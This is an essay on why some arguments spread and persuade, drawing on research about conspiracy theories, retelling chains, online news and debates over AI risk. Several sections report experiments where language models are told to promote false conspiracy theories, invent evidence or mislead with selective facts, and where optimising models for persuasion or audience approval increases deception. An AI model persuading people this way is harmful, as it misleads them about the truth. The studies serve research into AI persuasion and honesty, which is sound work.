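Some features help an argument spread by keeping people convinced for longer. Suppose everyone who hears an argument believes it at first, and each believer tells one new person every ten months. If believers have a 10% chance each month of being talked out of it, they believe it for ten months on average and tell one person, so the argument's fitness is 1. If the argument includes a reply to objections that halves this chance, they believe it for twenty months on average and tell two people. Each round of hearers is then twice as large as the last, even though the argument is no more convincing on first hearing.

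The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman call a reply that protects a belief system from criticism an "immunizing strategy" if believers bring it in from outside, and an "epistemic defense mechanism" if it is part of the belief system itself. Lecture slides by Ondráček (2021) list the types they distinguish. These include changing what a claim means when it is challenged, treating contrary evidence as support, and explaining away criticism by pointing to the critics' motives, as when a psychoanalyst takes a patient's rejection of an interpretation as a sign of resistance.

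In Dennett's example, believers in a conspiracy used its power to explain why there was no evidence for it. *The warped epistemology of conspiracy theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) describes how believers can explain away contrary evidence in the same way, by claiming that the conspirators planted documents or bribed witnesses. Believers also regularly accuse the academics who study them of wrongdoing.

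Real conspirators do plant documents and bribe witnesses, so some philosophers argue that one should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence and not reject it for explaining away contrary evidence as the conspirators' work. That is reasonable, but if believers would have taken any result of an investigation as consistent with the theory, they can't count the actual result in its favor.

Boudry and Braeckman's evidence is that the same defenses against criticism recur in belief systems that otherwise have little in common. Selection would explain this, since belief systems without such defenses would lose followers. But believers might also keep inventing the same few replies independently, as Sperber's theory of cultural attraction would suggest.

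### Obscurity taken for depth

Sperber described another feature, obscurity, in *The Guru Effect* (2010). People normally assume that a speaker who demands effort from them has something to say that is worth the effort. If they also trust the speaker's authority, they may take a passage they can't understand as a sign of depth and keep looking for an interpretation that justifies their trust. Others do the same, and each person takes the others' admiration as evidence that there is something to admire.

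The psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan is a common example of an obscure writer. Some of his followers defended the obscurity by saying that it reflects the nature of the unconscious, so a feature that makes his theory hard to criticize is counted in its favor. Obscurity may also help a text survive unchanged, because readers who can't put a passage in their own words have to quote it.

Difficult writing can be worth the effort. A student who can't follow a physics textbook is usually right to assume that it makes sense, because many people have worked through the calculations and used them to make predictions. Obscurity becomes a problem when admirers rely on one another's judgment and nobody has checked the argument.

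Obscurity probably helps an argument spread only if the author is famous and the audience can't ask questions. On Change My View, where most writers are strangers and anyone can ask what a sentence means, Na and DeDeo found that users who wrote impersonally about concrete matters changed minds most reliably, with a 32% advantage. Those who wrote in a personal and abstract way had a 28% disadvantage.

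### Language models as retellers

People now often read a language model's summary instead of the original, so the model's biases can affect which parts of an argument reach them. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield tested this in 2023. They gave an early version of ChatGPT the stories from five earlier experiments with people and had it retell its own retellings. It kept much the same content as people do. Negative, threatening and social information survived better than the alternatives, as did details that fit gender stereotypes or violated intuitions about biology. This is probably because models learn from text people wrote, which already contains what people like to repeat.

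That model is several generations old, and developers have since changed how they train models to write. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) examines a related question, which information survives when AI systems communicate with one another. A model's bias matters more than any one person's because a thousand people can ask the same model to summarize an argument, and the bias can affect every summary in the same direction. If they retold the argument themselves, some of their individual quirks would cancel out.

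### From stories to arguments

Most of these experiments used stories, rumors or news items, so their results may not apply to arguments with several steps. In the triclosan chains, a piece of information had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each retelling after the first two. If premises disappeared at that rate, a five-premise argument would have a 33% chance of surviving one retelling intact and less than a 4% chance of surviving three. But a premise may be easier to keep than a story detail, because a hearer who understands the argument can work out what is missing. The experiments don't measure how much this helps.

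People can forward an argument without remembering it. Stubbersfield cites research in which the preference for negative, disgusting and threatening content was stronger when people had to recall the material than when they only had to select it. Memory experiments may therefore overstate how much threatening content helps an argument spread when people share it as a link.

Unlike a catchy phrase or an obscure style, a threat can be a good reason to pay attention. If ignoring a true warning would do 100 times as much harm as heeding a false one, it makes sense to heed any warning with more than about a 1% chance of being true. People who follow this rule will spread many false alarms and still be better off than people who wait for proof. The alarming version of a message also isn't always the less accurate one. Moussaïd and colleagues ran their experiment in 2013, and their paper cites a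 2014 study in which Yueh and colleagues reported that triclosan promotes liver tumors in mice. The participants lost or distorted most of the information in the articles, but they weren't necessarily wrong to worry.

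## Does being true help an argument persuade and spread?

The truth advantage is the amount by which true claims or sound arguments persuade or spread better than false or unsound ones. It largely determines whether selection makes the circulating version of an argument more or less accurate. It can be zero or negative, and it can differ between persuasion and transmission because people don't pass on everything they believe.

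### Why truth might have an advantage

People who believed everything they heard would be so easy to exploit that they would do better to stop listening. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and five colleagues argued that human communication has lasted because listeners protect themselves, using mental abilities that the paper calls epistemic vigilance. Some of these abilities help listeners judge a speaker's competence and honesty, and others help them check a claim against what they already know. Someone who hears that the local library has closed may wonder how the speaker found out, and may also remember seeing people go in that morning.

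If listeners don't trust a speaker enough to take a claim on their word, the speaker can offer reasons. Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory of reason, published in 2011, holds that human reasoning evolved for this exchange, both to find arguments that will convince others and to evaluate the arguments others give. The theory predicts that people will judge other people's reasons more strictly than their own. In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested this by showing people their own earlier arguments about logic problems as if someone else had written them. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own arguments, and they did so more often when the argument was for a wrong answer.

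If people evaluate arguments this well, a good argument should be able to spread a conclusion that seems wrong at first. Nicolas Claidière, Trouche and Mercier tested this in 2017 with a reasoning problem that has a counterintuitive answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In large groups, the correct answer to the researchers' problem spread when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. The researchers also passed the answer along chains of people, and it survived without loss if arguments came with it. Knowing that a majority favored the answer didn't help, and the authority of the person giving it made little difference.

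This is strong evidence that a sound argument can spread because it is sound. But anyone who follows the bat-and-ball argument can check the answer immediately, which is not possible for most public questions.

The philosopher Ray Scott Percival makes a similar case for ideologies in *The Myth of the Closed Mind* (2012). An ideology has to keep winning converts to survive, and potential converts want reasons. Its advocates therefore have to make claims that outsiders can understand and so can criticize. They can escape criticism by making the doctrine vaguer, but a vague doctrine gives outsiders less reason to join. Percival concludes that an ideology must stay open to argument to spread.

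A doctrine can keep its false parts even though recruiting exposes it to criticism. Recruiters can choose whom to approach. Many people join a movement because their friends belong to it, and they learn the doctrine later. Parents also pass ideologies on to children who are too young to ask for reasons.

### Why falsehood might have one

Dishonest advocates can invent claims as interesting as they like, and they can also keep changing an argument until it convinces people. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) compare the possible result to supernormal stimuli, products such as sugar that satisfy cravings without the benefits that once made those cravings useful. They suggest that a good enough search for convincing arguments might find "supernormal arguments" that appeal strongly to people's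 sense of what is plausible but have little to do with the truth.

A simple model illustrates how much such a search could help. Suppose the persuasiveness of possible arguments follows a normal distribution, and honest advocates have ten accurate arguments to choose from, while dishonest ones can invent a thousand. On average, the best of ten is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand is about 3.2. The dishonest side will then usually have the more convincing argument, unless accurate arguments are on average about 1.7 standard deviations more persuasive. Further searching has diminishing returns, since the best of a million is only about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. Repeated retelling can serve as this kind of search.

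Jones and Bergen also give reasons to expect truth to help an argument persuade. A true explanation is consistent with itself and with the evidence, whereas someone defending a false one may have to hide contradictions. Groups can also correct individuals' errors. How much this helps the truth depends on how well listeners notice contradictions, so theory alone can't settle the question. They propose a test that doesn't require deciding what is true. If the same persuader can move people toward either side of a claim, its power to persuade doesn't depend on the claim's truth.

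### One persuader arguing both sides

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. One wrote that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. Each participant then discussed their theory in writing with a language model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

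The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory, which started at about 55, fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The difference between the sizes of these changes could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theories slightly stronger, at 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.8 for the arguments against. The second experiment used the ordinary version of GPT-4o and found similar changes, a fall of 12.9 points and a rise of 11.9.

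Large shifts in belief were more common among people who heard the true side, a difference these averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The false side made many people slightly more sympathetic to the theory, but people were more likely to give it up after hearing the true side. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, though the later experiments showed the same pattern.

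The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. After a second conversation in which the model corrected its false claims, participants in the first experiment believed the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start. But the model corrected them immediately and addressed the specific claims they had just heard, which rarely happens when people pick up a false argument from a friend.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories was about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. Arguing for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than in the earlier experiments. One reason is that in 15% of these conversations the model didn't try to defend the theory and often argued against it instead. When it did defend the theory, the effect was still about a third smaller than with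 the ordinary model, so false evidence probably accounted for part of the original effect.

However, the model could mislead people with accurate claims too. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favor of a theory, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. The model, like partisan newspapers, selected suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them. Checking each sentence of such an argument therefore won't stop it from spreading.

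The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Three of the four models raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory and lowered it by 17 to 25 when they argued against it. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to support it, and belief fell by 14 points. Among the three that complied, the models that made more false claims weren't consistently more persuasive. About 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's claims in support of the theories were false, compared with 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's, yet Claude raised belief by more. Three models are too few to support a general conclusion, but the comparison doesn't suggest that being free to invent evidence is a large advantage.

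Truth had a much clearer advantage when participants wrote something for other people. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After the model argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. After the three compliant models argued for the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by 4 to 9 points, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

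Changes in belief don't explain this gap, because private belief moved about equally far in both directions. The gap was just as large among people whose beliefs hadn't moved toward the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, a false argument can be as persuasive as a true one and still spread less, because the people it convinces are less willing to repeat it. But the posts were hypothetical. Being wrong about a conspiracy theory is also unusually embarrassing, so people might not hesitate to share a false argument for a respectable conclusion.

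### What the hearer already knows

Costello and colleagues chose theories that participants were unsure about, which may be why they found so little difference in average persuasiveness. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) looked at people with different levels of confidence. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an advisor. The advisor, usually a language model, argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned, right or wrong.

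Across the four experiments, models that disagreed with a participant persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. These figures cover only conversations in which the model's record, if it had one yet, was unrelated to whether its current answer was right. The advantage of arguing for the right answer was about 1 percentage point among participants who were initially 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points among those who were initially 90% confident.

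Most of this increase came from people who were initially right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's estimated chance of talking them out of the right answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who were initially wrong, the chance of correcting them fell only from 83% to 77%. A likely explanation is that people who are confidently right often know something about the subject that helps them see what is wrong with a false argument, and people who are confidently wrong have less of that knowledge.

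The estimates come from an exploratory analysis, so the exact figures may not hold up. The larger advantage would also apply only to a minority of beliefs. Participants were at least 90% confident in just 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

The advantage also seems to come from the exchange of arguments. In one experiment, some participants had a conversation with the model, while others saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct. Among those who never learned whether they had been right, the conversations changed people's minds 81% of the time when the model argued for the truth and 48% when it didn't. The messages alone changed people's minds 25% of the time when they were true and 32% when they weren't. This fits Claidière and colleagues' finding that the correct answer spread through discussion and not through people showing each other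 their answers.

Some false positions are hard to defend in conversation. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine, and models that had to argue for day five gave up in 54% of conversations. Across all questions, models abandoned a false position in 8% of conversations and a true one in 1 of 1,467.

In the last experiment, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, while the language model succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The truth advantage may therefore be smaller for skilled persuaders, although the difference between the two gaps, 32 and 15 points, could be due to chance.

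The human advisors' gap between true and false positions came mostly from insincere arguments. When people argued against their own earlier answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if their new position was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. When false arguments spread by word of mouth, many of the people repeating them believe them, so they don't have the difficulty that people seem to have in defending something they think is false.

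### Selecting for persuasion on purpose

Two experiments have used language models to test selection for persuasiveness, with apparently opposite results. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) used a method called DebateQD, which started with 35 short instructions on how to debate, in seven families that included logic, authority, flattery and deception. Two copies of a model read the same text and argued for different answers to a question about it, each following one of the instructions. A third copy, which hadn't seen the text, decided which side was right. After each tournament of these debates, the researchers discarded half the instructions in each family and had a model write variations on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations.

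The researchers compared two ways of scoring the instructions and kept everything else the same. The first gave an instruction a high score if it helped a debater convince the judge, whether or not the debater's answer was correct. The second gave a pair of instructions a high score if the judge chose the correct answer. The researchers then measured how much the judge's accuracy dropped between the questions used for selection and new ones. The drop was up to 14 percentage points smaller with the instructions selected for persuasion. On new questions, the judge was often at least as accurate with these instructions as with those selected for truth.

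The advantage was strongest when the researchers used only a few questions, sometimes just three. Selection for truth can then favor instructions that happen to work on those questions. With a medium-sized model and 100 questions, selection for truth did slightly better.

The judge got better at telling who was right when both sides had a capable advocate. This doesn't mean that the more persuasive arguments were the true ones, because every instruction had to work for the right answer half the time and for the wrong answer the other half. In Reedi and colleagues' example run, the logic family led at first, but the deception family overtook it in the last two generations. The researchers warn against selecting for persuasion alone because it can reward deception.

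El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that competition for an audience usually made messages less honest. They had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the first two models on the versions that most of the audience preferred.

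El and Zou checked the models' messages for five kinds of harmful content, such as false claims about a product. After training, such content was more common in nine of the ten cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. One post said that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the news article said at least 78.

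Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Misleading product claims rose from 2.3% to 2.6% of one model's pitches, and disinformation rose from 5.7% to 7.2% of the other's campaign statements. The most striking increase, 189% for disinformation on social media, was from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's posts. Disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% of the other model's posts. Selection by an audience tended to increase deception, but the great majority of the selected messages weren't deceptive in the ways El and Zou measured.

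In Reedi and colleagues' experiment, debaters had an opponent who had read the same text and could point out a false claim. In El and Zou's, the competing writers never responded to each other, and the audience saw only the messages. Reedi and colleagues also measured how often the judge was right, while El and Zou counted deceptive messages. Debate could make individual arguments more deceptive and still help the judge find the right answer, as long as the other side exposes the deception.

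In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

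This doesn't show that people find false claims more convincing than true ones. They may have responded to the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims may also make more mistakes. But if people favor arguments with many factual claims and don't check them, selection can make arguments less accurate even though nobody prefers falsehood.

### True and false stories online

The best-known study of how truth affects actual spread is *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They examined about 126,000 Twitter cascades (an original post and all its retweets) from 2006 to 2017, all about stories that fact-checkers had investigated. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted. Automated accounts didn't explain the difference, because they spread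 true and false stories at about the same rate.

Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories spread in a different pattern from true ones, with longer chains of retweets. When Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalyzed the data in 2021, they compared true and false cascades of the same size and found that these differences almost disappeared. False stories still had larger cascades on average. The simplest explanation is that they spread in the same way as true ones, but each person who saw them was somewhat more likely to pass them on.

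A small difference in fitness can produce a large difference in reach. If a story's fitness w is below one, each initial hearer leads to an average of 1/(1 − w) hearers in total. A story with a fitness of 0.90 therefore reaches an average of 10 people for each initial hearer, and one with a fitness of 0.95 reaches 20.

These results don't apply to everything people share. Fact-checkers tend to investigate stories that are already spreading and that somebody doubts, so ordinary true news is mostly missing from the data. Vosoughi and colleagues got similar results for a second set of stories that fact-checkers hadn't chosen, but these were also rumors.

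The Twitter results seem to conflict with those of Costello and colleagues, whose participants were more reluctant to share false claims. But retweeting takes one click, while those participants had to write their own post about a theory they had just discussed. It may also be that the false stories on Twitter would have been more interesting, if true, than the accurate ones. Vosoughi and colleagues found that the false stories were more novel, although novelty alone didn't make people share more in the controlled experiments described earlier. The two studies suggest that truth helps more when people have thought about a claim before passing it on, but no experiment has directly compared the two situations.

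### When truth has the advantage

Quick feedback gives true arguments an advantage. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. By the fifth conversation, an advisor that had always been right persuaded them 95% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 61% of the time. In the second experiment, participants never learned the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%. Without feedback, people still sometimes resisted the false arguments, but they didn't become more skeptical of the advisor who made them.

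The third experiment repeated this with questions that participants had answered correctly and with great confidence. In the last conversation, the model always argued for a wrong answer. With feedback, it succeeded 67% of the time if it had been right earlier and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who listen to weather forecasts get this kind of feedback every day, but people who hear an argument about the effects of a new school system may wait twenty years for it, and may still disagree about what the system caused.

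Listeners also need a reason to care about being right. A voter has little reason to care whether an argument about trade policy is good, because one vote hardly ever changes the policy. Jones and Bergen describe the view, which Mercier defends, that people's mistaken beliefs are mostly ones that have little practical effect on their lives.

People who stand to lose by being wrong can still be misled if they can't check what they hear. Jones and Bergen cite an experiment by Joe Benton and colleagues in which participants had 30 minutes to make a simulated business decision based on 40,000 words of material, with a $30 bonus for getting it right. Of those whose AI assistant aggressively tried to mislead them, 56% chose wrongly, compared with 19% of those with a helpful assistant.

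Prior knowledge makes an argument easier to check only if it is relevant to the claim. Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate their knowledge of physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves as more expert got more questions right before the conversations, but they were no harder to persuade. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were more resistant, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in reported enjoyment. General expertise may therefore protect people less than a willingness to work through the particular argument.

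Rebuttal can help people judge arguments about things they don't know. In an experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues that Jones and Bergen describe, people had to answer questions about a story they hadn't read. They were right 60% of the time on their own and 88% of the time after reading a debate between two language models that had read it. More capable debaters made people more accurate. But when people heard from only one model and it argued for a wrong answer, they made more mistakes if the model was more capable.

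The debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment could support their claims with verified quotations from the story, but most public debates have no equivalent. The researchers also made sure that both sides had an advocate who knew the material. Outside an experiment, a false argument goes unanswered unless somebody cares enough to learn it well and write a reply.

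## Why can a one-sided case look unanswerable to those who know it best?

A case can look unanswerable to the people who know it best, even if it is wrong, because most of those who would object stopped listening early. In a blog post, the economist Philip Trammell described how this can happen without anyone being dishonest or unusually gullible. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the post at length.

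### How hearers drop out

In Trammell's model, people hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, such as that Sikhism is true or that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money. Each person judges the strength of the round with a random error that averages zero. Those who find it too weak stop there. The others raise their remaining objections and hear a second round of arguments in reply, and so on.

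Even if hearers' errors in scoring a round average zero, the hearers who stay tend to be those who overrated it. Suppose people keep listening if they score the round above zero, the round deserves −0.5, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About 31% of hearers will stay. Their average score will be about +0.64, so they will think well of a round that deserved too low a score to keep them listening.

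Trammell also considers a case that consists of a long chain of plausible steps. Suppose it has five steps, all of them necessary, and 80% of hearers accept each one, whatever they think of the others. If people stop listening at the first step they reject, about 410 out of 1,000 will hear the last step, and 328 of the 1,000, or 33%, will accept the conclusion. But a believer who talks to others who have heard the whole case will find that 80% of them agree.

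The skeptics also look mistaken when believers consider them one at a time. Each skeptic objects to a particular step, and 80% of the people who considered that step rejected the objection. A believer can truthfully say this to each of the 672 skeptics, even though they are two-thirds of the people who started. The forecaster Nuño Sempere reported in 2023 that some enthusiasts about AI risk describe a similar experience. They say that every newcomer rejects the theory for a different reason, and that they can persuade each one, but only by discussing that person's objection.

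A better case would lose fewer people. If 95% of hearers accepted each of five steps, 77% would accept the whole case. Believers could tell the better case from the weaker one if they knew what share of the original hearers each convinced, but they seldom know this because people who lose interest after the first step don't usually report back.

The example assumes that a hearer's judgments of the five steps are unrelated, which is unlikely because some people trust long theoretical arguments and others don't. Suppose half of the hearers accept each step 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time. The first step still convinces 80% of hearers. But 82% of those who accept the first four steps come from the more receptive half, so the fifth step convinces 90% of the people who reach it. Agreement grows from step to step even though the later steps are no better than the earlier ones.

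Charlie Steiner, commenting on Noosphere89's post, questioned whether people hear arguments in sequence and stop at one they dislike. Steiner suggested they might instead pick up all the arguments at different rates and eventually lose patience with the whole subject. Steiner didn't think this would make much difference, and it doesn't change who ends up knowing the case best, but it does change the skeptics' objections. Someone who has lost patience with the whole case may not reject any one step that most people accept. They may object instead that long chains of reasoning about the future are usually wrong, and a believer can't answer that by defending the steps one by one.

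### When an early claim puts critics off

If people stop following an argument at the first step they reject, a bad early step protects the later ones from criticism. 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer whom Noosphere89 quotes, compares this to advance-fee fraud, in which a stranger promises a fortune to anyone who first pays a small sum. An incredible story drives doubters away early, so the swindler spends time only on those who might pay. 1a3orn suggests that an abrasive leader can have a similar effect on a movement. Critics stop reading, and followers then notice that nobody has refuted the leader's arguments. On this view, selection among belief systems would favor such features whatever the believers intended.

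Suppose only 20% of hearers accept the first of the five steps, while 80% still accept each of the others. Out of 1,000 people, 102 now hear the last step instead of 410, and 20 reject it instead of 82. That is a quarter as many objectors to the last step, but the number of believers also falls to a quarter, from 328 to 82.

An off-putting claim therefore helps an argument spread only if the lack of criticism makes the remaining believers stay much longer or recruit much harder. The comparison with fraud is weak here because a swindler wastes time on every skeptical correspondent, whereas someone who hears an argument and rejects it doesn't hinder its spread unless they talk others out of it. 1a3orn's suggestion is most plausible where a few expert critics could do a lot of damage and are also the people most annoyed by the early claim. It remains a conjecture, since 1a3orn supports it only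 with the fraud analogy.

### Who bothers to reply

Critics who think a view is nonsense also seldom put much work into answering it. Sempere gave this as one reason for distrusting very high estimates of AI risk. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments.

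Sempere quoted a fellow forecaster who compared this to Christian apologetics, the reasoned defense of Christianity. Many more people work full time as apologists than as critics of apologetics. The apologists have prepared answers to all the common objections, and most of their critics have never heard them. The forecaster guessed that people who dismiss AI risk would also give poor reasons if asked on the spot, but might build a much more competitive case if forced to work on it for years.

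Unequal effort can make a debate look lopsided even if the two sides have equally good arguments to find. Suppose one side has thought of 100 arguments and the other of five, and the quality of each argument is a random draw from the same range. The best argument then comes from the side with 100 95% of the time. But the side that put in more effort may also be right. The same forecaster noted that defenders of evolution had once built up a similar collection of answers to creationists.

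Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to Sempere. MIRI is known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Bensinger argued that every widespread claim faces some selection. People probably say twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but they can still judge whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. When both sides of a question have had plenty of advocates for decades, selection usually means a reader needs a few more minutes to find the key arguments. It doesn't mean the reader has to remain uncertain however strong the arguments look.

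Bensinger is right that selection matters only if it is strong enough and favors one conclusion. His remedy also works well for a reader who has heard only one side. But a search finds only arguments that somebody has written down, so it misses the objections that people would have developed if they had stayed interested.

Bensinger thought the pressures on intellectuals favored, if anything, arguments against AI risk. Machine learning researchers far outnumber the people who worry about AI risk, and they have financial and social reasons to say that their work is safe. But he also wrote that academics have a strong incentive to ignore the topic, which was Sempere's worry. Bensinger suspected that machine learning researchers kept quiet mainly because they didn't feel they had a strong argument. Their silence would be evidence for the case for AI risk if they had studied it and found no flaw,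 but only very weak evidence if they had never looked closely, and an outsider can't easily tell which is true.

Raemon, another commenter on Noosphere89's post, at first held back from accepting the arguments about AI risk because clever arguments can convince people of things that aren't true. Raemon stopped holding back after reading critics' replies over about four years, because critics such as the economist Robin Hanson didn't seem to understand or address the main points.

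Bad replies are evidence for a case only to the extent that a flawed case would have attracted better ones. If critics put in much less effort than advocates, their replies will often miss the point whether or not the case is sound. A reader who has already accepted every step will also tend to find objections to those steps weak. Raemon's later experience is better evidence. Some critics eventually dealt with most of the real points, and Raemon still found that none of their counterarguments made AI look safe. Lack of effort doesn't explain that finding as easily, although the finding is one believer's judgment of the other side.

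Noosphere89 agreed that poor criticism is some evidence, but said that selection effects are so strong and so hard to remove that arguments can give people only very limited evidence. This is too pessimistic about arguments that people can check for themselves, like the one about the bat and the ball, but more reasonable for a long case about the future, where each step is a matter of judgment.

### Paying skeptics to stay

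Audiences are usually self-selected. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, speak at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median attendee already saw about a 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, although Kestin and Soares also told their respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

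The event lasted about an hour and included the talk, a conversation that raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. People who knew the arguments better were no more convinced than the rest of the audience before the event, and slightly less convinced afterward. This doesn't fit a simple version of the filtering of hearers, but the audience was already limited to people interested enough to come.

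Some of the audience may also have dropped out during the event. Kestin and Soares had 129 people answer the first survey, but 40 of them didn't answer the second, and the main results leave them out. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the average increase of 6 percentage points is an overestimate.

A better test of filtering would keep unconvinced people listening to the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute had already come close to this in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although the organizers rewarded persuasive arguments. The median probability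 that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. Some readers objected that the skeptics hadn't spent enough time on the arguments or hadn't heard them from the right people.

The institute responded with a smaller, more intensive project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants could work up to ten paid hours a week. The skeptics read material on AI risk and could question experts from organizations including DeepMind. Members of the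 two groups argued in an online forum and in regular one-on-one video calls, where each had to summarize the other's views.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to policymakers' response to AI, not to the skeptics' arguments.

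Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. At the end of the collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. But a reader pointed out in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* that the skeptics' account of the other side left out at least one argument, made by a concerned participant, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The omission matters because the skeptics thought extinction was the outcome that required many things to happen, and an outcome looks less likely when it depends on a long chain of events.

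The skeptics also thought the first step was likely. Their median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% in the concerned group. They had doubts about later steps, such as whether AI systems would develop goals that led to human extinction and whether even a powerful AI could kill everyone. They also tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, much like the people in Steiner's version of the model who lose patience with the whole case.

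The commenters disagreed about how much the lack of movement shows. One pointed out that the institute had chosen these superforecasters because they were skeptical, so their response is weak evidence of how a random group would respond. One of the two domain experts in the skeptic group replied that the result was still informative, because 80 hours of study could have exposed holes in the skeptics' early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points. The 2022 tournament also partly answers the objection, because the organizers hadn't selected its superforecasters for their views on AI.

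Trammell expected that most people picked at random and made to hear all the arguments would not be persuaded. The two projects are consistent with this, and show that well-informed people can stay unconvinced. But random error explains the results poorly. If the skeptics had merely happened to underrate the first few arguments, many more hours of argument should have changed some of their minds, provided the case was strong. If the concerned participants had happened to overrate those arguments, the skeptics' best objections should have reduced their concern more.

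Lasting differences between people, like those between the receptive and resistant halves in the earlier example, fit better. If people differ in this way, hearers are filtered more strongly than Trammell's simple model implies, because each step removes more of the same kind of person. This doesn't show which kind of person judges such arguments better. With only 22 participants, the project also provides little evidence about what the lasting differences are.

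Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation for the tournament result, that people looked for evidence confirming their views because nobody would soon prove them wrong about the distant future. They also found that strong proponents of AI risk expected other people's long-range estimates to be higher than they were. People would make this mistake if the filtering of hearers had left them mostly among others who agreed with them, but people often overestimate agreement with their views for other reasons.

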